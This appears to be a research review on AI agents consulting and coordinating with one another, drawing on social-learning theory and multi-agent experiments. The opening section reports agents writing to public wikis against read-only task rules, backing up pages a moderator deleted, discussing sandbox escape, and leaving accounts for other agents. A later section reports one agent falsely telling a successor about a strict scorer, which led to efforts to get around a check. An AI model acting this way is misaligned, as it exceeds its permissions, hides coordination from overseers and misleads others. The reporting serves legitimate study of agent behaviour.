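Some agents have gone further and addressed one another directly on public websites. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on September 4, 2026, documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on a little-used German wiki. The agents were working on timed web searches. They usually had five questions, with plenty of time for the first and sometimes only about a minute for each later one, so answers already found by other agents were very useful. The task allowed them to read the web but not write to it. The four investigators believe that these agents were separate from those on the July board.

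The agents' first successful posts, on May 24, were lists of links useful for the task. Activity jumped on June 16, and agents began to message each other, ask for answers and pool results. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that they made about 13,000 edits in the following week. This surge looks like the snowball effect in termite building, but OpenAI may simply have started more agents. When a moderator began deleting pages, one agent noticed and made a backup copy. The posts stopped on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

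Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 names. The number of agents could be different, since an agent could use several names. OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that the agents had reached, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

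Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents arrived at one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have reinforced its use, so that later agents started out knowing where to go. Another possibility is that similar models facing the same problem think of the same places. The investigators' own search lends this some support. When they asked Kimi K3, a different company's model, for sites where agents might be able to post, the second wiki it named was the software behind the German wiki. The agents' reasoning might settle the matter, but the investigators had only the posts.

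The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a smaller case in its *Incident Report* (August 2026). The report covers 122 agents that attempted a hacking exercise with open access to the internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This agent wrote its messages for other agents to read, which the shared-store experiment could not establish for any of its agents.

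## When agents consult others instead of working alone

An agent that has found other agents still has to decide whether to consult them. Consulting them uses part of its budget, and what it learns may be wrong or irrelevant. Animals and people face a similar choice, and biologists have worked out in some detail when learning from others should be worthwhile.

### Social learning strategies

The theory distinguishes individual learning, or finding something out by one's own trials, from social learning, or learning from what others do, say or leave behind. Copying others avoids trial and error, but its value depends on what they know. A rat that eats only what its elders eat is less likely to poison itself than one that tries every unfamiliar food, but it never discovers a food that its elders have missed.

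In 1985 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that natural selection should favour rules for when and whom to copy. Kevin Laland later called these rules social learning strategies. One is to copy when learning alone is risky, takes a lot of effort or gives uncertain results. A 2018 review by Kendal and colleagues covers the evidence for this strategy in people and other animals. *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals* describes an experiment in which researchers taught some bats a sound that always meant food, and others a sound that meant food only half the time. Bats that had learned the unreliable sound were more likely to switch to the one a neighbouring bat was using.

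Another strategy is to copy those who face the same problem. A farmer gains little by copying a neighbour's choice of crop if the neighbour's soil is different. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to following the majority, which helps when the same behaviour is best for the learner and for those it copies.

In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (2011), Morgan, Rendell and colleagues tested nine such predictions on 255 people, nearly all students at one Scottish university. In one task, 61 people had to say which of two tones was higher. They could either listen to the tones or look at the answers of one, three or five other people. Each playing of the tones cost 10, 20 or 30% of the maximum payoff. A higher price made people more likely to look at others' answers. Each one-unit rise on the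 study's standardised price scale multiplied the odds of doing so by about 2.8 (95% interval 2.2 to 3.6).

In other tasks, people copied more when the question was hard and when they felt unsure of their own answer. Those who felt unsure were wrong more often, so copying more helped them. People also preferred to copy high scorers, but their own rank had no clear overall effect on how often they copied. They seemed to trust their own judgement somewhat more than that of others.

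### Why copying may not help a population

A population that copies is not necessarily better off than one that does not, even if copying takes little effort and is done sensibly. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment has two possible states, each with its own best behaviour. The right behaviour adds an amount b to an animal's fitness (its success in leaving offspring), and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which both states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps learn for themselves. They always find the right behaviour but lose a share c of the benefit. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, without this loss.

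Let q be the share of copiers, and let p be the chance that copied information is still current, meaning that nothing has disturbed the environment since some animal learned it directly. With probability 1 − q, the animal that a copier picks had learned for itself, so its information was current at the time. With probability q it was a copier too, and its information was current with probability p. In both cases the information is still current one generation later only if no disturbance has come in between, which has probability 1 − u. Once p has settled, therefore,

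p = (1 − u) × [(1 − q) + q × p],

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − u)(1 − q) / (1 − (1 − u)q).

Rogers reached the same expression by adding up the chances that the information is one generation old, two generations old, and so on.

A copier is right with probability slightly above p, because outdated information is still correct half the time by luck. This luck does not affect the average payoff, since outdated information gains b as often as it loses b, so a copier's expected benefit is p × b. In *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) assume so many possible behaviours that luck hardly ever helps. Their version replaces change over time with migration between different habitats, and an expression of the same form gives the chance of being right.

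Suppose that u = 0.1, b = 1, and learning alone lowers an agent's payoff by 20% of the benefit. Payoffs then depend on the share of copiers as follows.

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
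| 1 | 0 | none left | 0 |

As long as copiers do better than individual learners, they leave more offspring and their share of the population grows. It stops growing at 0.56, where both kinds get a payoff of 0.80, the same as everyone would get if nobody copied. The population would do slightly better with fewer copiers, but at that lower share each copier still does better than an animal that learns for itself, so the share keeps growing.

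The share at which copying settles is

q = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)c).

If the penalty for learning alone doubles to 40%, the share of copiers rises from 56% to 83%, and the average payoff falls to 0.60. So copying when the penalty is high can be right for each individual without helping the group. Biologists call this Rogers' paradox, though Deffner and McElreath (2022) remark in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that it is counterintuitive but not a true contradiction. They found that it persists in populations where several generations live side by side.

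### Checking what one copies

Snerdwumps, the imaginary animals in Rogers's model, copy blindly. Rogers noted that the model does not let them prefer to copy successful animals, improve on what they copy, or choose a way of learning based on how good the available information is.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed an escape. A critical social learner copies first, and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour turns out to be unsatisfactory. Suppose that every snerdwump does this, with the same numbers as before. Everyone then ends each generation with the right behaviour, and the next generation can simply copy it unless the environment has changed. Since that happens in at most one generation in ten, the average payoff is at least

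1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98,

compared with 0.80 under blind copying. Information no longer goes stale, because the animals pay for individual learning in exactly those generations when the old answer has stopped working.

The gain from copying first depends on checking being easy. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, assume that an animal can tell that a behaviour is wrong without knowing which one is right, and that this takes no effort. If checking took as much effort as learning, copying first would have little benefit. Enquist and colleagues also found that their strategy can fail when copying is very inaccurate or takes much more effort than learning alone, or when the environment changes very fast. In some conditions simulated by Rendell and colleagues, blind copiers even outcompeted the ones that checked.

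AI agents can often easily check what others give them. An agent that borrows a program can run it on its own data, and an agent that receives a measurement can sometimes repeat it. Experiments can test whether agents make these checks and whether they consult others when the theory predicts they should.

### Five copies and a message board

Eichhorn and colleagues gave each agent eight hidden mathematical functions. A function took six numbers and returned one, and only three of the six affected the result. The agent could choose inputs and see the outputs, but only for a fixed number of queries per function. It then had to submit a program that predicted the function on 4,096 new inputs. The score for each function was

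1 / (1 + E),

where E is the mean squared error. A perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5.

Each run had five agents, all copies of one model, and each agent's stated objective was its own average score. In runs with the board, the instructions had one extra sentence that announced the board and named the tools for reading and posting. In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, although nobody told them so, and each agent had eight queries per function. By pooling their data, they could have had 40 observations of each function instead of eight.

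The table lists the 13 models by their scores without a board. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Model | Company | Score alone | Messages per run | Gain with a board (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | .679 | 35.4 | +.104 (.090 to .119) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | .652 | 27.7 | +.113 (.060 to .173) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | .629 | 28.5 | +.314 (.284 to .341) |
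| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | .617 | 4.8 | +.012 (.005 to .020) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | .615 | 4.6 | −.006 (−.029 to .019) |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | .600 | 6.9 | +.015 (−.004 to .032) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | .583 | 8.2 | .000 (−.030 to .027) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | .582 | 7.1 | +.023 (.001 to .050) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | .577 | 0 | +.001 (−.012 to .017) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | .527 | 0 | −.021 (−.045 to .001) |
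| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | .504 | 0 | +.010 (−.014 to .033) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | .502 | 1.1 | +.019 (−.015 to .049) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | .443 | 0 | +.014 (−.016 to .039) |

Three models sent 74% of all messages, and only they gained much. One of them, Argon, raised its score from .629 to .943. If its errors had been equal on all functions, its mean squared error would have fallen from about 0.59 to 0.06. Luna and three of the four Claude models never posted.

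Argon gained almost three times as much as Sol with about as many messages, so the amount of talk does not explain the difference, but timing may. In one Astra run, the agents first shared results after spending seven of their eight queries per function. In an Argon run on the same functions, one agent asked the others early on to hold their queries, and they waited for its first results before taking measurements that complemented one another. These are single runs, but the messages as a whole also fit this explanation, since requests for action made up 18% of Argon's statements, compared with 8 or 9% for Sol and Astra. GPT-6 Astra labelled the statements, and no human independently repeated the labelling.

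The gains show that individual agents benefited from talking, but the experiment did not test whether the group beat the independent-agents baseline. That would have required pooling the data from the agents that worked alone and fitting a program to all 40 observations. Argon's agents may well have beaten this baseline, since they chose their measurements jointly.

### Where the agents fit the theory

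Eichhorn and colleagues then varied the two most important factors in the theory. For Luna, Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra, they set the budget at 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function, and had the agents share none, half or all of their functions.

As predicted, all four models that posted at all posted more when agents' functions overlapped, averaged over the budgets, though the statistical evidence is strong only for Sol and Astra. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before reading a peer's message, whether or not they shared functions. After the first reading, they posted another 7.7 if they shared none and another 31.8 if they shared all. Agents could not know in advance whether their problems matched, so they asked, and how much they posted afterwards depended on the answer. In one run without shared functions, a Sol agent compared its values with a peer's, reported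 that they did not match, and never posted again, which is close to what a critical social learner does.

The results gave less support to the prediction that agents consult others more when learning alone is hard. A small budget makes individual learning hard, so agents with only four queries should have consulted others the most. Terra and Fable did post more at small budgets, but Sol and Astra, the two most talkative OpenAI models, posted and gained most at 8 and 16 queries. With 32 queries they had little need of help, which one Sol agent noted was "probably enough", and the gains largely disappeared.

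Eichhorn and colleagues had allowed for this by predicting that scarcity would increase communication only if peers had something to offer. All five agents always had the same budget, so a cut increased each agent's need for help and reduced what its peers could offer. But this condition makes the prediction hard to refute, and it does not fully explain the drop. With four queries each, the five agents still had 20 observations per function between them, five times what any of them had alone. Their transcripts suggest that they missed the opportunity. They asked for general advice and described their own approaches, but seldom requested particular data or noticed that they shared functions. Eichhorn and colleagues did not try a run in which one agent had few queries and its partners had many, which would separate need from supply.

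Another difficulty is that they mostly counted posts, whereas the theory concerns taking information from others. Fable's agents often posted without reading anything from a peer. In most runs they looked at an empty board, worked alone and posted a summary at the end. How often they read messages, however, fits the theory better than Sol's results do. When all functions were shared, 30% of Fable's agents read a peer's message with a budget of four queries, 4% with eight and none at 16 or 32. For Sol the figure rose from 46% at four queries to 80% at 16, then fell back to 46% at 32.

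The comparison between models also fits poorly with the idea that agents copy others when they learn badly alone. The models that scored lowest by themselves had the most room to improve, but they were mostly silent. This evidence is limited because models differ in their training as well as in their need for help, and using a board well takes skill. People also vary widely in how much they learn from others, as van den Berg, Vu and Molleman (2024) point out in *Unpredictable benefits of social information*. Weak models do sometimes make contact. Some small models did so readily in the shared-store experiment, but there an agent only had to save a result for its own use.

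All 13 models ran at a low reasoning setting. At a higher setting, some of the silent models might have recognized that the board was useful.

### A note in a folder

Eichhorn and colleagues removed the message board from their experiment because it was a kind of invitation, which the agents on the July 2026 board did not have. They planted their note in a shared folder instead. The note came from a fictitious "Agent 006", which had eight tasks and asked others to post their task numbers and observations so that they could look for matching functions. The researchers assembled it from messages that real agents wrote in earlier experiments.

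Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight queries. They wrote more when they shared functions, and all the models that replied wrote less with 32 queries. Terra wrote less than Sol or Astra, and Fable rarely wrote. Luna wrote nothing in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their assignment or might not be trustworthy. One of them shared a dataset without a message, and a Terra agent planned to share its data but finished without doing so.

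When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

Unlike the note, an empty folder gives an agent no reason to think that anyone else will look there. Agents that can write to a common space may therefore work separately until one of them leaves a message for the others, as PHASEONE10841 did on the July board. Some agents may have answered the note because developers train language models to respond to requests, not because they were looking for help. The effects of budget and overlap suggest that this doesn't explain all the replies, since mere compliance should not depend on how many queries an agent has.

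Agents didn't need initiative to find the note, because they were all instructed to explore their workspace, including all subdirectories, and to read the files in it. The experiment therefore measures how agents respond to a first message, and provides little evidence of how often they would look for one.

### Copying at equal cost

In these experiments, posting and reading used some of an agent's steps and tokens but none of its queries, and the researchers did not hold total token use equal. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) counted the tokens agents used for copying and for working against the same budget. They then compared groups whose members could observe one another with groups of independent learners that had used the same total number of tokens.

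Jha and colleagues' simpler experiment is a version of a standard puzzle called a bandit. Ten agents played 100 rounds on 25 options, each with a fixed average reward that the agents did not know. In every round, an agent could look at what one peer had just chosen and earned, and then had to choose an option itself, all within 4,096 tokens. The researchers adapted the design from a computer tournament. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues report in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* that the tournament's most successful strategies relied almost entirely on learning from others.

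A simple algorithm also gained from observing peers, so a benefit was possible. At equal token use, none of the three small language models tested did reliably better or worse when it could observe peers, though the estimate for GPT-OSS-20B was clearly negative. All three earned 30 to 52% less reward per token with peers in view, but the drop was statistically reliable only for GPT-OSS-20B.

Once agents could see a good option, they gathered on it and tried fewer of the others, so the group missed better options that nobody had looked for. Poor choices of what to copy were not the cause. When a GPT-OSS-20B agent used a copied option, that option was better than the best one it had found by itself in 93% of the cases that allow a comparison. This resembles Rogers' result, except that the rewards never changed, so the copied information did not go out of date.

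Some agents also used so many tokens deciding whom to observe that they had none left to act. Agents running Qwen3-14B completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they could observe peers, compared with 98% when working alone. Jha and colleagues tried reserving half the tokens for the choice, and separately tried forcing agents to explore alone in 15% of rounds. Each change fixed its intended problem, but neither made observing peers reliably better than working alone.

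In the second experiment, the agents could improve what they copied. Each agent kept a library of skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. It could revise a file, test it, copy one from a peer, or leave the library unchanged. The task was to write answers that met several precise constraints at once. Jha and colleagues ran six groups of five agents per condition with each of two larger models, and each group learned for 49 rounds.

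At equal cost, groups that could copy scored 0.14 percentage points higher than independent learners with GPT-OSS-120B (standard error 0.35) and 0.98 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash (standard error 0.85). Neither difference is statistically significant, but with six groups each the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. GLM groups that could copy improved sooner, though independent learners had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS groups that could copy used about a third fewer tokens for learning, partly because a copied file came with its test score, so the agent did not have to run a token-heavy evaluation.

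Copying also made the skills within a group more alike. By the last round, the five skills in use in a GPT-OSS group descended from one early revision on average, compared with nearly five among independent learners. One agent's early choice therefore shaped the whole group's work, whether that choice was good or bad.

These results are compatible with Argon's large gain, because the agents in the two experiments had different things to share. In the function-fitting experiment, each agent held measurements that its peers lacked the resources to collect. The agents with skill files all trained on the same 100 examples, so copying could save them work but not give them new data. The models also differed, and nobody has tested Argon or Astra while counting every token.

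The agents may also have been poor judges of when to copy. Jha and colleagues replaced their decisions with a rule that chose at random between revising one's own skill and copying a peer. Groups under this rule used less than a quarter of the learning tokens used by a search program that worked alone throughout, and finished within about one percentage point of its accuracy. In a further test, each agent got four chances to observe a peer. GLM groups that spread these over the whole run finished 2.4 points above groups that used them all in the first ten rounds, because peers had produced more worth copying later in the run. Argon's agents did well by talking early, but they were agreeing on what to measure next, whereas agents that can only copy finished work have to wait until a peer has produced some.

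## Whether agents working together find more than agents working apart

Experiments that let agents consult each other gave mixed results. Gemini 4 Argon's agents scored far higher with a message board, but agents that could copy each other's skill files did not clearly beat independent learners at equal cost. Whether a group finds more by communicating depends on how much work the communication saves and how many tokens it uses.

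### How sharing speeds up a search

Agents that divide a search avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model benefit most from this, because they tend to start searching in the same place. Suppose a fault is in one of 27 places and each of four agents can check nine of them. If all four check the same nine, they find the fault a third of the time. If each picks nine at random, they find it 80% of the time, and if they divide the places among themselves, they always find it.

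Agents can also use messages to direct effort to promising areas. An agent that finds a flaw in how one program reads dates can suggest that others check how theirs do. Agents can easily share tools too, because a program that took one agent an hour to write takes another a few seconds to copy.

The gains can be much larger on problems with many steps, where agents build on each other's progress. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, describe a simple model of this. A task needs m improvements in a fixed order, and a test confirms each one. Let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for step j. If the agents work apart, the task is complete when one of them has done every step:

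T_apart = min over i of (X_i1 + X_i2 + … + X_im).

If they share each improvement as soon as someone finds it, the fastest agent at each step sets the pace:

T_team = (min over i of X_i1) + … + (min over i of X_im).

Suppose one agent needs 1, 6 and 2 hours for the three steps of a problem, and another needs 5, 1 and 4. Working apart, the first agent solves it first, after 9 hours. Working together, with the faster agent doing each step, they need 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

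The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps that each take an agent one hour on average, and four agents have five hours each. Park and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success in the next minute does not depend on how long it has been searching. Under that assumption, the chances of finishing are as follows.

| How the four agents work | Chance of finishing in time |
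|---|---|
| Apart, with the best result counting | 12% |
| Sharing progress, with four different searches at each step | 99.5% |
| Sharing progress, but in two pairs that duplicate each other | 54% |
| Sharing progress, but all making the same search | 3% |

Sharing therefore makes the group do worse if it leads all the agents to search in the same way, which Park and colleagues call herding. It also doesn't help in this model when the task has only one step, because there is no partial progress to share.

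The model leaves out the tokens that agents use to communicate. If 45 agents each send one message to all the others, together they have 45 × 44 = 1,980 messages to read. A 500-token report uses 22,000 tokens once 44 agents have read it. This still saves tokens overall if the report spares even one of them a 30,000-token search, but the tokens are wasted if nobody needed it.

Agents can save tokens by reading shared records less often, but then they miss each other's updates. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents improving an XML parser with a shared log of attempts and a shared set of notes. They submitted the same change two minutes apart and got the same score. The second agent had read the log only at the start of its session, before the first submitted. It then posted a note claiming its next direction so that its teammate would avoid it. Such a claim prevents duplication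 only if the other agent reads it before starting work, and both agents went on to add the same four error codes.

### Anthropic's search for software flaws

Anthropic published the best-known comparison between communicating and separate agents in August 2026. It gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum, and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Anthropic compared this group with its usual method, in which each agent independently searches an assigned part of the code. The figures below are for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

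| | Forum of 45 agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |

The forum found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents and used about four times as many tokens, or about a third as many tokens per flaw. However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the forum's flaws lay elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

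A rough calculation supports this. If about 133 of the forum's flaws were in the core directories, dividing all its tokens by that number gives some 200,000 per flaw, against 310,000 for the independent agents. This overstates the forum's tokens per flaw, because it includes tokens spent searching other directories. But the comparison also favors the forum in another way, because its agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, while the independent agents had to search the sections they were given. The forum's advantage may come from its agents' messages or from their freedom to choose where to search, and this experiment cannot separate the two. Separating them would require a third group of 45 agents with the same freedom and 27 million tokens but no forum, with duplicates removed from their pooled findings.

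The independent agents found only 21 flaws, and the forum agents also found 12 of them (57%). Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, although the overlap could not have exceeded 21. The forum agents missed the other nine flaws even though they were free to search the code containing them, so assigning agents to particular sections seems to catch some flaws that a free search misses.

The forum's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, both of which could plausibly help agents find more together than apart. They also kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate, so they had not exhausted the easy ones. The choice of model mattered a great deal, and a forum of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws.

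### Teams that shared a directory

Park and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. Each team consisted of copies of one model working on the same task, with no assigned roles. They shared a directory containing a message log, a record of scores, and numbered slots for claiming different approaches. The independent agents used for comparison had the same model, tools and budget per agent. The teams' instructions told agents to publish findings with evidence, so their coordination was not spontaneous. To limit herding, the instructions also told agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better, and to keep some variation of their own even then.

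The tasks were quite different. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games that come without rules, so players have to work out the aim and the controls. In polyomino packing, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the compression task, they make the smallest file that can recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with 99.4% accuracy. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 practical command-line jobs.

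| Task and measure | Model | Working apart | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4% (best of 3) | 4.6% (team of 3) |
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% (best of 5) | 8.0% (team of 5) |
| Packing score after 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 (best of 60 agents) | 0.945 (best of 20 teams of 3) |
| Packing score after 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 (best of 12 agents) | 0.922 (best of 2 teams of 4) |
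| Size of digit classifier | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes (best of 4) | 1,957 bytes (team of 4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.4% (either of 2) | 60.7% (team of 2) |

On ARC-AGI-3, it took 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but this doesn't account for the gain, because the 33 independent agents used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five they matched.

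The gain is concentrated in a few games. Teams of five completed only four of the 25, and one of these, LP85, contributes about a third of their total. No single agent solved LP85 in 64 attempts, while teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. The 64 failures make a single-agent success rate above about 4.6% unlikely, and even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would solve the game only 21% of the time. Most of the other games were too hard for this model under any arrangement, though teams got further than independent agents in 18 of the 25.

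Park and colleagues also gave one agent the whole budget of a team of five. It solved LP85 in at most 10% of trials, so in this game five agents that talked did better than one agent with five times the budget. With a fifth of the normal budget each, however, five communicating agents did worse than a single agent with the same total. Over the full set of games, independent agents did better until each had produced about 400,000 tokens. Teams seem to need time to organise before sharing helps.

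In the packing task, agents built on one another's work. One agent noticed that its team's programs left gaps between pieces, and proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible. Its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the proposal in the log, reimplemented the method without looking at the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to use fully. A third counted contact with the walls of the rectangle as well. The team's score rose from about 0.80 to 0.945, above the previous record of 0.894.

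In the compression task, three agents adopted the fourth's design within ten minutes and then worked on different parts of it. Later, an agent whose branch had fallen slightly behind the best version combined its own idea with a teammate's, and the merged design led to the final solution of 1,957 bytes. The best human solution that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes.

The packing and compression figures compare the best runs on each side, so they are better evidence of how far a team can get than of how a typical team performs. At least in the three-hour packing test, both sides had 180 agent-hours in total.

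Teams did no better than independent agents on Terminal-Bench. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the official test ran only after the agents had finished. In the other tasks, agents could check each step by clearing a level or getting a score, so they could tell which of their teammates' ideas were worth copying. This fits the theory of critical social learning, in which copying helps when checking is easy. But the comparison also favoured the independent agents, because two of them produced two answers and only one had to succeed, while a team produced a single answer. With two team trials and a difference of under two percentage points, the result is weak evidence that communication did harm and only moderate evidence that it did not help.

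### Learning to divide a search

Park and colleagues gave their teams detailed instructions on how to work together. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, instead trained small models to organise themselves. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. Each team had four copies of one model, which could send messages and read them whenever they chose. If any member succeeded, the whole team earned

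1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used),

and otherwise it earned nothing. Needless messages therefore reduced the reward.

In one task, agents had to find the exit from a maze of 391 rooms. Each junction had three doors, and the exit could be in any of 27 rooms at the far end. Each agent explored its own copy of the maze and had 8,192 tokens, usually too few to search all of it. For the baseline, the researchers trained agents individually, with the same number of practice runs and the same token allowance each, then had several of them search separately.

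All the agents saw the doors listed in the same order. Teams without messaging favoured the first door and did much worse when the exit lay behind the third. Teams with messaging did about equally well wherever the exit was, because their members claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. Communication cut repeated exploration by nearly half. Switching off messages during training and testing lowered a four-agent team's success rate by 19 percentage points.

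The advantage over separately trained agents was smaller. With four agents, it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, teams led significantly, by about seven points. The largest lead at any group size was 9.4 points. In very large groups, separate agents found the exit nearly every time, so communication mainly reduced the number of agents needed. Six communicating agents did nearly as well as eight separate ones. The teams' token efficiency was not measurably worse.

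Agents rewarded only for reaching the exit themselves did about as well in the maze as agents that shared a reward, because each could use the others' reports. This matters for spontaneous coordination, where agents usually have separate goals.

In another task, each agent held one number and the team had to return the complete list in order. Agents working apart cannot do this, so the experiment compared training methods. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time when they trained on a shared reward, 35% when they learned by imitating successful teams, and 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own answer. Adding agents makes the task harder, and all the trained teams struggled with sixteen. If each of the other agents' numbers has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent gets the full list 86% of the time in a group of four but only 46% of the time in a group of sixteen.

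Training seems to have been essential to the teams' advantage. The models first learned from examples of good exploration, which for teams included messages. Without this training, communicating teams did not do significantly better than separate agents in the maze. Jha, Faria and colleagues trained each type of team only once, so repeating the training might give somewhat different results.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system called Economy of Minds that also improved with practice. Its agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, and those whose actions help complete a task earn more. A group of specialised agents running Llama 3.1 at first solved 15.9% of a set of maths problems, while a single agent using the same model solved 51.9%. After adapting on practice problems, the group reached 57%. The system's designers plan to compare it with single models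 using the same amount of computation but have not yet done so, so the group's final lead of five points may only reflect more computation. The group's low initial score still shows that a badly organised group can do much worse than a single agent.

These results can be reconciled with those of Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, whose agents gained no clear advantage from copying. Those agents tended to gather around the same few discoveries. Park and colleagues tried to prevent such herding by instruction, and the maze teams learned to avoid it. Jha and colleagues' agents also worked for themselves and could not plan a search together. The maze teams benefited from knowing where others had already looked, and a copied skill file does not provide that information.

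### Pooling work across budgets and owners

Agents can also gain by passing work to whoever has the budget to continue it. Wijk and colleagues reconstruct an example from the July 2026 board, where a newcomer with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a larger budget asked it for its full notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research" and posted an encoded file with its findings and the projects under way. After seeing that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, the newcomer decided not to check it again.

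The second agent in effect continued the first agent's exploration, which had lasted well over ten hours. If the two had worked apart, the second would have spent part of its budget rediscovering what the first had found. But PHASEONE10841 also told its successor, falsely, that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their answers, and the successor went on to organise large projects to get around a check that did not exist. Nobody has measured how much effort the notes saved or how much the mistake wasted.

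Public projects try to pool work among agents that belong to different people. In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a language model and tests whether the change helps. Austin Baggio, who helped make a collaborative version called autoresearch@home, describes it as a research collective whose members share computing power. An agent reads the current best result, proposes a change and runs an experiment. Other agents can learn from the outcome through a shared memory and avoid repeating the experiment.

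BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports that over 80 agents ran more than 2,300 experiments in the first four days and produced ten findings about training. Karpathy's original program, it reports, ran 276 experiments in two days, of which 29 led to improvements. The collective ran about four times as many experiments a day, but extra machines alone could explain that difference. BestHub is a secondary source, and its experiment counts don't measure what the shared memory added. Measuring that would require running the same agents on the same machines without it.

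An earlier system, *AgentRxiv*, let several automated laboratories share their findings. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose from 70.2% to 78.2% with techniques that the laboratories discovered. Here too, the gain is measured against the starting point, not against laboratories that worked apart. The same limitation applies to some much larger efforts. Park and colleagues mention that about 10,000 agents running at once produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but this does not show how much the agents gained from one another.

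### Two million agents and few replies

If communication helps small teams, a very large population might solve problems that no small team can. *Superminds Test* examined this possibility on Moltbook, a social media platform with over two million AI agents. The researchers posted problems from accounts that looked like ordinary members' accounts to see what other agents would do. Nobody had told those agents to solve problems or work together.

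The hardest posts contained 2,158 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Agents gave the right answer in at least one comment on 0.19% of them, and the discussion as a whole arrived at the right answer on 0.14%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which many Moltbook agents use, did far better when the researchers asked them directly, answering 7.0% and 15.7% correctly.

The main reason is that 98.4% of the posts got no comments. Only 35 questions received any, and on those the difference was small. Comments contained the right answer to four of the 35, and whole discussions reached it for three, while the two models working alone answered five and seven correctly. This suggests that discussion added little, since 76.5% of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, but 35 questions are too few to be good evidence that it made the agents worse. The researchers also removed comments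 that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better with the hints, five did worse and one did the same.

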